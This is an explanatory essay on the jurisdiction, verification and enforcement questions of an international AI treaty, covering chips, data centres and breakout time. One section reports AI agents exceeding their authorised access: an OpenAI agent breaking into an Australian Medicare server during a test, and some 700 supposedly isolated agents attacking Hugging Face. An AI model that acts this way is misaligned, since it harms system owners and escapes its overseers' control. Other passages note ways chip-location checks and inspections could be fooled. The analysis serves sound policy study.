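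North Korea's case also differs in a way that favours the AI treaty. North Korea has its own uranium and made its plutonium in its own reactor, so it could continue its weapons programme under sanctions. A state outside a coalition that included the United States, China and the main chip suppliers would have no comparable domestic source of advanced AI chips, and would have to rely on its existing stock and whatever it could smuggle.

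## Deciding where and to whom the rules apply

Once drafters know which states will join, they have to decide what each state is responsible for. A state can promise to control what happens in its territory, what its citizens and companies do anywhere, or both. The choice matters for AI because the chips, the engineers and the owner of a single training run can be in different countries. If the treaty is vague, each government can plausibly say that another government was responsible for stopping the run.

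### The grounds for making a rule

Governments usually justify a law by pointing to a link between themselves and the conduct it regulates. Territory is the strongest link, since a state may regulate whatever happens inside its borders, whoever does it. Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. Ships and spacecraft also have something like a nationality, which comes from the state that registers them. Under the effects principle, a state may also regulate foreign conduct that causes harm at home, as American and European authorities do when companies abroad fix the prices of goods sold in their markets.

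Ownership is a weaker basis for jurisdiction. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice treated a company as a national of the state where it was registered, although most of its shareholders were from another. A government can order a parent company at home to restrain a subsidiary abroad, but other states often object when it orders the subsidiary directly. In 1982 the United States barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that this broke international law, and the United States lifted the ban within five months.

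The classic judgment on these questions arose from a collision on the high seas in August 1926 between the French steamer *Lotus* and a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*. Eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France argued that Turkey could prosecute him only if a rule of international law permitted it, while Turkey argued that it could do so as long as no rule prohibited it.

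The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's court, sided with Turkey in 1927 by its president's casting vote after the judges split evenly. In the text that WorldCourts reproduces, the majority distinguished two powers. A state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty allows it. But a state has wide freedom to apply its laws, in its own courts, to what people did abroad. Turkey had arrested Demons in a Turkish port, and the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which the court treated like Turkish territory. It would have been unlawful for a Turkish warship to send an officer aboard the *Lotus* at sea to take evidence.

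The second half of the ruling has lost support. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* already argued that no state's criminal law can bind anyone outside its territory. Few lawyers would go that far now, but most think that a state needs one of the recognised links to regulate conduct abroad. States also reversed the result for collisions by treaty, so only the ship's state or the officer's own state may now prosecute. The first half, on enforcement, still stands, which is why inspectors need the host state's permission to enter a foreign data centre. A party to an AI treaty can still make it a crime for its citizens to take part in an unlicensed training run anywhere in the world, and can arrest them when they come home.

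### How existing treaties and laws draw the line

By default a treaty covers each party's own territory, but it can be written to reach further. Article VII of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contains three duties. Each party must prohibit people and companies from carrying out banned activities on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction. It must not permit those activities in any place under its control, which would include land its army occupies. And it must extend its criminal law to its own nationals anywhere in the world.

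The third duty covers only "natural persons" (human beings). A state must treat it as a crime when one of its chemists makes nerve gas abroad, but the convention does not oblige it to prosecute a company for what the company does overseas. This gap matters more for AI than for chemical weapons, because companies with thousands of staff and contractors build frontier models. An AI treaty that copied Article VII would also need to cover companies registered in or managed from a party state, and make them responsible for the subsidiaries they control.

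The law of the sea uses registration to assign jurisdiction over ships. Under Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (online copy from La'o Hamutuk, a Timorese research group), a ship on the high seas is under the exclusive jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, with a few exceptions. Article 94 requires the flag state to keep a register, have its ships surveyed and make sure that their officers are qualified (Centre for International Law, *1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, 1982). Another state that suspects neglect may report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate. If the flag state does nothing useful, the convention gives the complaining state few other options at sea.

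Shipowners can choose which country's flag to fly. The convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two fifths of the world's shipping tonnage, and most of the owners are based elsewhere. An AI treaty that gave sole responsibility to the state where a developer or data centre registers would encourage companies to choose where to register in the same way. Port rules are a partial remedy for shipping. Under Article 211, states may set pollution requirements as a condition of entry to their ports, so a ship that its flag state regulates poorly must still meet the requirements of the countries where it unloads. Countries with large markets could similarly set conditions for AI developers who want to sell there.

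Outer space has the strictest rule on private companies. Under Article VI of NTI's *Outer Space Treaty* (1967), a party is internationally responsible for national activities in space even when a private company carries them out, and must authorise and continually supervise that company. Under Article VIII, the state that registered a space object retains jurisdiction and control over it. Under vLex's *Convention on registration of objects launched into outer space*, states that take part in the same launch decide together which of them registers the object, and may make a separate agreement about jurisdiction.

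A similar clause for AI would make a government answerable for its developers' conduct, even conduct it had not ordered or known about. That would be a large concession from the United States and China. The space powers accepted Article VI in 1967, when governments ran nearly all space activity and answering for private companies required almost nothing of them.

The European Union's AI Act, a law rather than a treaty, reaches furthest. Under Article 2, it applies to any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the Union's market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to foreign providers and users of an AI system whose output is used in the Union. If a firm in Singapore uses AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Spain, the Act can apply even if the software runs only in Asia.

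It is not entirely clear how far the EU AI Act reaches beyond the Union. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out that the Act's introductory recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, while the binding article says only "used". If use alone is enough, a foreign company could fall under the Act because a customer forwarded a document to Brussels without the company's knowledge. Drafters of an AI treaty should pick one of the two wordings.

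The EU AI Act has leverage over foreign companies mainly because they want to sell in Europe. The Commission can fine a provider or order a model off the market, but it can't enter a data center in Texas. Article 2 excludes military uses, as well as research and development done before a system or model reaches the market. The Act doesn't apply to a company that trains a model on another continent and offers neither the model nor its output in the Union.

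Geographical wording can also fail when engineers find a technique that satisfies the words but defeats their purpose. The Outer Space Treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on badly chosen legal terms, describes how the Soviet Union soon developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle. On the usual reading, these missiles were never in orbit. A treaty on "data centres in the territory of a party" could be evaded in a similar way.

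### One training run in five states

Suppose a company with its head office in state A wants to train a model that requires a licence under the treaty, but the company doesn't have one. It rents chips in B through a subsidiary registered in C. Its engineers sit in D and control the training run over the internet. When the run ends, someone copies the weights to a server in E. States A to D are parties to the treaty, but E is not.

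| State | Link to the run | What it can do on its own | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Head office (nationality) | Fine the parent, prosecute its managers, seize assets in A | The chips and the records in B |
| B | Chips (territory) | Inspect the building, demand records, cut off the run | The owner, and the weights once they have left |
| C | Subsidiary (nationality) | Fine or dissolve the subsidiary | Almost everything, if the subsidiary is only a mailbox |
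| D | Engineers (territory) | Question or arrest them, seize their computers | A run that continues without them |
| E | Copy of the weights (territory) | Anything its own law allows | Nothing within E, but it has no duty to act |

B is the only state that can stop the run directly, but it may know only that a tenant from C pays its bills, since the traffic is probably encrypted. A knows the company best and has the most leverage over it, but has to learn about the run from someone else. If the treaty only required all four states to prevent unlicensed training on their territory, A and C could argue that none had taken place there.

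The other two grounds let more states claim jurisdiction. If someone later used the weights in E to attack a hospital in another country, that country could prosecute under the effects principle, but it would have to wait for a suspect to travel there or for a friendly state to extradite one. If the rented chips were on a ship on the high seas, the flag state would take B's place.

Of the four parties, the treaty most needs A and B. Losing C would change little, provided that B looks past the subsidiary to its owner. Without B, nobody could lawfully switch off the chips, and enforcement would depend on how much the parent company fears A. Without A, B could still end this run, but the company could look for another country to host its chips. If neither A nor B joined, D could arrest the engineers, but the company might hire new ones elsewhere. A careful text would therefore place overlapping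 duties on the host of the chips and the home state of the company, and require each to tell the other what it finds. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its parties to give each other legal assistance.

The United States claims jurisdiction on one more ground, which would apply even if it were none of these five states. Its export rules cover many foreign-made chips because their makers used American technology or tools. Other governments dislike the practice, but chipmakers mostly comply because they can't easily replace their American suppliers.

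### Rented chips

Renting servers remotely is common today, and something close to the example has already happened. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained models there on rented servers with Nvidia chips, and taken the results home. This let the company use the chips without smuggling them into China. It had used a subsidiary in Singapore and later one in Malaysia.

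American export controls deal mainly with who receives a chip, and much less with who uses it remotely. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they may need a licence if they know a customer based in China will train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would bring remote access under export control more generally, though it would also need to pass the Senate.

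*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine areas of AI policy to identify where states gain most from acting together. It finds strong benefits in overseeing the companies that provide compute, and lower or mixed benefits in controlling the distribution of chips. The ranking is a matter of judgment, but the part about providers fits the example, because a strict rule in B alone would send the customer to a cheaper provider with looser checks in a neighbouring country.

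Cloud providers also have a nationality. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all American, hold more than half of the world's cloud market and run data centres in dozens of countries. If the treaty made each party responsible for its cloud companies everywhere, the United States would have to make these three identify the large customers of all their data centres, including those in countries outside the treaty. A non-party might object, and could pass a law forbidding the companies to hand over records. They would then have to disobey one of the two governments, and American companies would usually find it harder to disobey their own.

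### Training in several places, and published weights

Engineers can also divide a single training run among several countries. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect and its partners trained a model called INTELLECT-1 on machines on three continents, using up to 14 groups of eight chips at a time. The model has 10 billion adjustable numbers and learned from a trillion pieces of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per adjustable number for each piece of text, the run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about a fiftieth of what DeepSeek-V3 took, but it exceeds the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require approval. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 chips unmonitored, so it would not have required monitoring of any of these groups on the basis of size.

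Any limit therefore has to apply to the whole training run and count every chip used, whichever country the chip is in. No host country could apply such a limit alone, because each sees only its own share. The natural solution is to make the developer's home state responsible for the total and each host responsible for reporting its part. The problem is still small. Slow connections between distant sites waste computing time, and the largest companies have so far preferred to link sites within one country, as Microsoft did in 2025 with data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia. None of them has disclosed a frontier run split between countries.

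Published weights are harder to regulate because nobody can recall the copies. The developer's home state can forbid the release beforehand, but afterwards each state can only regulate what people do with the model on its own territory. The United States briefly controlled exports of the most advanced weights under a Biden administration rule. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes the rule as the first of its kind, with a presumption of denial for most destinations, and notes that the government rescinded it in May 2025. The rule did not cover weights that a developer had published for everyone. In the example, A could punish whoever sent the file to E only if A's law treated the transfer as an export.

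### Data centres at sea and in orbit

Some companies want to put chips where cooling or electricity is cheap and no neighbours will complain. Data centres at sea have so far been small and close to land. Microsoft tested a sealed one on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company runs a commercial one off the coast of Hainan. Both sites are in national waters, where the coastal state has full authority. The Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines announced plans in 2025 to turn a ship into a floating data centre and start operating it in 2027. A ship in port is subject to the laws of both the port state and its flag state.

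Farther out, Article 56 of the law of the sea convention gives the coastal state jurisdiction over artificial islands, installations and structures in its exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the shore. A fixed platform with chips on it would therefore need the coastal state's approval. It is less certain that a ship staying in the zone would need approval, because the convention preserves freedom of navigation there. The flag state would have sole jurisdiction over the ship only on the high seas. Even there, a ship housing a data centre would need fuel, spare parts and a fast connection to land, all of which parties to a treaty could refuse to provide if the flag state did not cooperate.

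By early 2026, orbital computing had only reached the stage of small tests. A Chinese group launched the first twelve satellites of a planned computing network in May 2025. In November, the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip and trained a very small language model on it. Larger projects had been announced but not built. Google planned to launch two prototype satellites in early 2027, and SpaceX asked the US communications regulator in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working closely together, so Starcloud's test is weak evidence about whether that could be done in space at a reasonable price.

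An orbital data centre would fall under the jurisdiction of its state of registry, and Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would require the company's home state to authorise and supervise it. Access for inspectors is the harder problem, because Article XII opens installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visits from other parties but doesn't mention satellites. Inspectors would in practice have to count the chips before launch. This could be workable, because few states can launch heavy satellites and a treaty could require each of them to check what it sends up. Those checks would also cover a company that registered its data centre in a state with lax rules, since it would still need one of the launching states to put it in orbit.

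### Data embassies

A data embassy is a set of servers that one state keeps in another under an agreement that protects them much as diplomatic law protects an embassy. Estonia has had one in Luxembourg since 2018 and uses it to store backups of government records in case an attack disables the originals. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent. Monaco has made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg.

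These examples store public records and do not train AI models, so they pose no difficulty for an AI treaty. The proposals go further. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments, and in some cases private customers, use data centres on Saudi soil under foreign law. Supporters see this as a way for countries without cheap electricity to use chips abroad while keeping control of their data, which is a reasonable aim.

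For a treaty, though, such an arrangement could prevent the only state able to switch off the chips from doing so. In the five-state example, B would have given up its right to enter the building. Inspectors could ask the guest state for access if it were a party, but if it were not, a party would be hosting training that nobody was obliged to control. The Chemical Weapons Convention's phrase "any place under its control" does not settle whether the host or the guest controls such a room. An AI treaty could avoid this dispute by making both states responsible and forbidding parties to grant immunity to large clusters.

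### When an agent breaks into a foreign system

In 2026, software from one country also did harm in another without anyone having ordered it. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The company had asked the agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, to research medical spending. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the task was part of an internal test of capabilities.

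Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents that the Australian government gave to parliament. The AI agent involved lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run instructions on the Medicare server through the public interface, without an account or a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

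OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. It wrote to the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes him as saying that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

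Australia's right to apply its law is very clear. The server was a government system and the effects were in Australia, so the reasoning in *Lotus* fits well. Applying the law would be harder, because offences of unauthorised access normally require someone to have intended to get in without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended that. Australian police also can't search the company's offices in San Francisco. They would have to ask the American authorities for evidence and for the extradition of any suspect. OpenAI will probably face no penalty for the breach, which Albanese called minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

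The government has chosen to change its law instead. On 10 November Albanese accepted a review's recommendations, including compulsory reporting of cyber incidents and misbehaving models, and announced a regulator that can impose large penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that reporting was voluntary and that they would welcome a duty to do it. The government is also considering an offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct, which might avoid the difficulty about intention. It plans to introduce the bill in 2027, so none of this is in force. The law should work reasonably well against companies that want Australian customers, but much less well against others.

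The attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, was larger but less clearly international. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, took part in it during a cyber test in July. Hugging Face was founded by French entrepreneurs but has its headquarters in New York, so this was mainly one American company's software breaking into another American company. But the site has users all over the world, and if the agents had damaged a French company's private files, France could have claimed jurisdiction as well. Hugging Face made the attack public four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, which suggests that an injured state might know little about an attack when it has to decide how to respond.

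Australia has a weak case against the United States, as opposed to OpenAI. A state normally answers for a private company's acts only if it directed or controlled them, or adopted them as its own. Cory Alpert notes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that there is no suggestion Washington ordered the intrusion. Apparently OpenAI didn't either. Many governments hold that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to harm others, but the United States does not accept this as a general duty in cyberspace. Nothing published shows that it knew about the agent in June, either. Australia could still protest or take unfriendly but lawful steps. Under a clause like Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, it would have had a claim against the United States.

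### Whether unauthorised access violates sovereignty

If a government's own hackers had entered the Medicare server in the same way, states would disagree about whether the intrusion broke international law. Kurosaki sorts their positions into three groups. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another's territory violates its sovereignty, whatever the effects. Most Western states, and others such as Japan, accept that sovereignty is a binding rule but see a violation only if the intrusion causes physical damage, a loss of function or interference with essentially governmental tasks. Britain does not accept that such a rule yet exists in cyberspace and relies on the ban on coercive intervention, while the United States has avoided committing itself.

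Under the first view, the Medicare incident would be a violation. Under the second, it probably would not be, since the website kept working and the agent left behind only a test file. It would not be a violation under the British view either, because nobody tried to coerce Australia.

The dispute has larger consequences for stolen weights. A spy who copies a model leaves the original working, so under the second and third views the theft may not be a violation. If it is not, the victim has no right to countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts permitted in response to another state's breach. It can still impose sanctions or expel diplomats. Corrupted training data raises a similar problem, because a model can behave normally for months until a particular input triggers the hidden fault. The victim can then prove an effect only long after the intrusion.

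Kurosaki thinks that customary law is moving towards the first view, and that states which want protection for their AI systems will find it hard to resist. That incentive is real, but he acknowledges that a majority vote does not create custom, and many supporters of the strict rule have little capacity to hack anyone. China and Russia defend sovereignty in cyberspace, while others regularly accuse them of intrusions. Kurosaki answers that a state which denies an intrusion leaves the rule intact, since it does not claim a right to intrude. His legal argument is sound, but spies deny things for many reasons, so their denials are weak evidence of what their governments believe the law is.

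An AI treaty could forbid its parties to enter each other's training systems, whether or not they do damage, which would settle the matter among them without waiting for customary international law. The United States and China would both gain protection for their most valuable models, but each would lose a way of finding out what the other is training. A government that doubts its partner's honesty may value that access more than the protection.

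## Detecting a breach and responding to it

A government tempted to break an AI treaty will ask whether the other parties would notice, whether they would respond, and whether they would do so before the forbidden model was finished. Soviet germ weapons show how badly enforcement can fail. In 1975 the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in the world. Western governments understood its scale only after a leading scientist defected in 1989. Britain and the United States complained to Moscow in private, and in 1991 the United States still signed a major nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union.

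### What takes the place of a police force

Treaties rely heavily on reciprocity: each party keeps the rules as long as the others do. This works best between states of similar strength that expect to deal with each other for years. If China secretly exceeded a cap on training runs, the United States would naturally respond by exceeding it too, and American companies would readily do so. But that would restart the race both governments had wanted to stop. If a government joined a halt because it believed superintelligence could kill everyone, threatening to retaliate this way would mean threatening to endanger itself.

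Retaliation in another field avoids this problem. The injured party can cut off chips, raise tariffs or cancel scientific cooperation while keeping its own training runs under the cap. Such sanctions would worry the United Arab Emirates, which relies on American chips, more than they would the United States.

A state that breaches a treaty also risks its reputation, because others will offer worse terms to a known cheat. The Soviet case suggests this is a weak deterrent for a great power, because other states need its signature whatever its record. Reputation probably matters more to smaller states that depend on foreign lenders, suppliers and allies.

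The Vienna Convention adds a legal remedy. Under Article 60, a material breach is either a rejection of the treaty that the Convention does not permit, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. A secret training run above the cap would qualify, while a late report probably would not. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured one may suspend or end it. A treaty with more parties gives them several options:

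- All the other parties, if they agree unanimously, may suspend or end the treaty, either for the violator alone or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any other party may suspend its own obligations if the treaty is of a kind where one state's material breach radically changes every party's position.

Lawyers usually give the breach of a disarmament treaty as the example of such a radical change, and the breach of a cap on training would fit too. Article 65 requires at least three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. A treaty can set its own rules on breach instead, and an AI treaty probably should, because suspension frees the other parties to train large models of their own but doesn't stop the violator's data centre from operating.

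Governments are often slow to use these remedies. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles, but it suspended its own obligations only in February 2019. A paper from the American think tank NIPP (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington typically avoids acting on violations to protect the arms control process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF case only partly supports this, because the United States did eventually leave. A delay of four and a half years would be far too long for a treaty on AI.

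### Ways to check compliance

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) split verification into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as training becomes more efficient, because training could then be done at small sites that look like any other building.

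| Method | What it can show | Access it needs | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase and shipping records | Who bought a chip and where it was supposed to go | Company documents | In use, but weak against careful cheats |
| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | An internet connection to the chip | About a year away for export controls |
| Inspections | Which chips are in a known building | Entry to the building | Ready, but slow and costly |
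| Checks on chip use | Whether known chips carried out a forbidden run | The chips themselves, and sometimes the code | Mostly still in development |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Whether an undeclared site exists | No permission from the other state | In use, but unreliable for small sites |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff saw or heard about | Private contact with staff, and protection for them | Proven elsewhere, but no AI treaty provides for it |

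Work on export controls shows most clearly how ready several verification methods are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that American officials, exporters or accredited auditors could introduce within about a year. It rates on-site inspections and remote location checks as highly effective, and document checks as weak. These ratings were made with smugglers and front companies in mind. A government that wanted to cheat would have more money and better engineers, and could control the site, so the ratings are probably too generous for a treaty.

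A trusted server can check a chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, the response time limits how far away the chip can be. In optical fibre a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. The chip proves its identity with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. The method also provides little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

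Records are better at showing who owns chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could do better. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips had no known owner. If the parties tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the treaty began.

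**Checking what chips do.** Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to find out whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which a data centre logs all its work and inspectors re-run a sample to check the log. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Inspectors would have to re-run the work on machines that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and no such facility exists yet.

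A cruder method limits the connections between groups of chips. In one version, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but only very slowly with anything outside. The outside connection is fast enough to send text but too slow to train efficiently with other groups. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. They also describe attaching secure processors to each chip that could check its work. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, but most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. In the meantime, inspectors can ask an operator to switch off chips whose use they cannot verify, which is reliable but leaves expensive hardware idle.

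**Inspections.** *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that visits to data centres are feasible now, but that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also need an accurate list of the chips that should be there. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly involved showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left. Inspectors therefore have to test equipment as well as count it. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the responsible US agency has the money and technology for its present duties, let alone for a treaty.

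**Intelligence.** Satellites can observe a country without its permission. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, they reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on about 2,000 chips in roughly two months. At the same power per chip, that cluster would draw about 2 megawatts, yet the run exceeded the ceiling in the MIRI draft. A party therefore could not rely on satellites alone to enforce that ceiling. Scher and colleagues would combine them with data on electricity use, supply-chain records and inspections of suspicious sites.

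**Interviews and whistleblowers.** People can reveal a project that cameras and satellites have missed. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to work for many kinds of AI rule, including rules on research, which leaves few physical traces. But an engineer who reports a secret state project may need asylum for their whole family, and small projects employ fewer people who might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of six largely independent layers, so that a state would have to defeat all six.

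### What inspectors learn along the way

Scher and Thiergart point out that more physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. But this access also creates security risks. An inspector who walks through a data centre learns how many chips the country has, how the building gets its power and where a bomb would do the most damage. A dishonest inspector might steal the model weights.

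Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a model of this problem. State B can arm in secret, and state A can respond with sanctions, strikes or an arms build-up of its own. B decides how far to open itself to monitoring. If B stays closed and A relies on its own intelligence, an agreement is possible only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

In this formula:

- τ is the chance that A notices B's attempt to arm before it succeeds.
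- λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one period.
- k is what the attempt costs B.
- S is the value that the two sides together save by having an agreement.
- W − V is how much better off B is once newly armed than it would be after A caught and punished it.
- δ, a number below 1, makes future gains count for less than present ones.

The left side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If cheating becomes more profitable or quicker, τ has to rise. B can raise τ by letting inspectors in, but A may also learn from the inspections how to win a war or an arms race against B. If A learns too much, it does better by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. B therefore has to be open enough to expose cheating without endangering itself, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

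In Coe and Vaynman's account, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it hoped to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam's palaces and at the office that had hidden the weapons programmes, because that office also protected him from assassination. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

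The INF Treaty shows one way to verify compliance while protecting secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. Negotiators later settled on narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Both sides knew that this would miss some violations. An equivalent for AI would report only whether a run had stayed below the limit, and the secure processors described above are an attempt at this.

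### Why civilian uses make this harder

AI has far more civilian uses than intermediate-range missiles do. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined 24 weapons technologies, several of them in more than one period, for how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology. Inspectors need to see more when the two uses look alike, and what they see is more likely to expose something unrelated to the inspection when the technology is widely used.

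Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has a narrow range of uses. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, yet inspecting it reveals little about the rest of a country's military or economy. States therefore accepted intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, which makes arms control difficult. They include cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970 in this category. The only agreement they found covering any of these was the Biological Weapons Convention.

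They expect AI to end up in the same zone, and they call the challenges "insurmountable". Their evidence is indirect, because their data cover weapons and the platforms that carry them but exclude components such as microprocessors. A limit on the size of training runs would also apply to both military and civilian uses, so inspectors could check the size of a run, which is easier than determining its purpose. The limit would not resolve concerns about secrecy, because a large data centre may serve hospitals, banks and an army at once, and its owner will want to hide all of them from foreign inspectors.

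Governments can make some treaties easier to verify by separating military technology from other uses. Soviet military and space rockets once used the same boosters and launch sites, which was one reason talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964. By the early 1970s the military rockets stood in silos and looked quite different from space rockets, and the United States stopped demanding inspections to tell them apart. If parties to an AI treaty kept military computing out of the sites where companies train large models, inspectors would see fewer secrets there. The military sites would then go unchecked, so the treaty would need another way to cover them.

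Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they build. Detecting a breach of a ban on using AI to attack hospitals, for example, requires no access to data centres, because the victims can observe the attack. They accept that this allows a response only after the damage. This approach may suit many military uses, but it can't help people who fear a first failure from which no one could recover.

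### Whether the response comes in time

Breakout time is how long a state needs to reach the forbidden capability once it decides to break the rules. As an illustration, suppose a state can build a data centre in four months. In 2024, the American company xAI reported building its Colossus site in Memphis in about that time, apparently the fastest frontier build on record. If training takes another three months, the breakout time is seven months.

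| Situation | Breakout (months) | Detection | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New secret site, ordinary sanctions | 7 | 3 | 6 | 2 months late |
| New secret site, prepared response | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 months early |
| Secret site already built, prepared response | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 months late |
| Declared site that expels its inspectors, prepared response | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 month early |

A late response can punish the violator but cannot undo the training run, since someone will have copied the weights. A secret site may take longer to build than xAI's four months, because xAI moved into an existing factory building and had no need to hide. But a state that already had a hidden cluster could skip construction, so the initial search for chips is especially important.

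The response time in the table must include everything until the run stops. If a government announces sanctions in month five and they begin to hurt in month twelve, they come too late. To respond within two months, the parties would need to have already agreed on what counts as proof and passed the laws that let them cut off chips, spare parts and rented computing. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a single participant could bring back UN sanctions in about a month. The three months' notice in Article 65 would use up the spare time in most of these cases.

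The timing of detection is also uncertain. Suppose that monitors have a 20% chance of noticing a new secret site in any given month. If the response takes six months, they have to notice in the first month, so the chance of stopping the run is 20%. Doubling the monthly chance of detection raises that to 40%. Cutting the response to two months instead gives the monitors five months to notice and raises the chance to 67%. In this example, preparing the response helps more than improving monitoring. The calculation assumes that the chance of detection in each month is independent of earlier months, which is too optimistic if the state has hidden the site well.

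### Governments that cannot control their own side

A government can also break a treaty it intends to keep if its companies or provinces ignore the rules. This is a particular worry in China, where local officials often carry out national policy and their careers depend partly on growth and investment. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in smoggy provinces such as Hebei under-reported emissions and interfered with monitoring equipment. Enforcement improved after Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed local governments. AI companies and data centres also bring provinces money and prestige. The developer iFlytek is a local champion in Anhui, and much of Guizhou's growth has come from cloud computing. Nothing suggests that either province is hiding a forbidden project, but both would have reasons to protect a successful company from inspectors.

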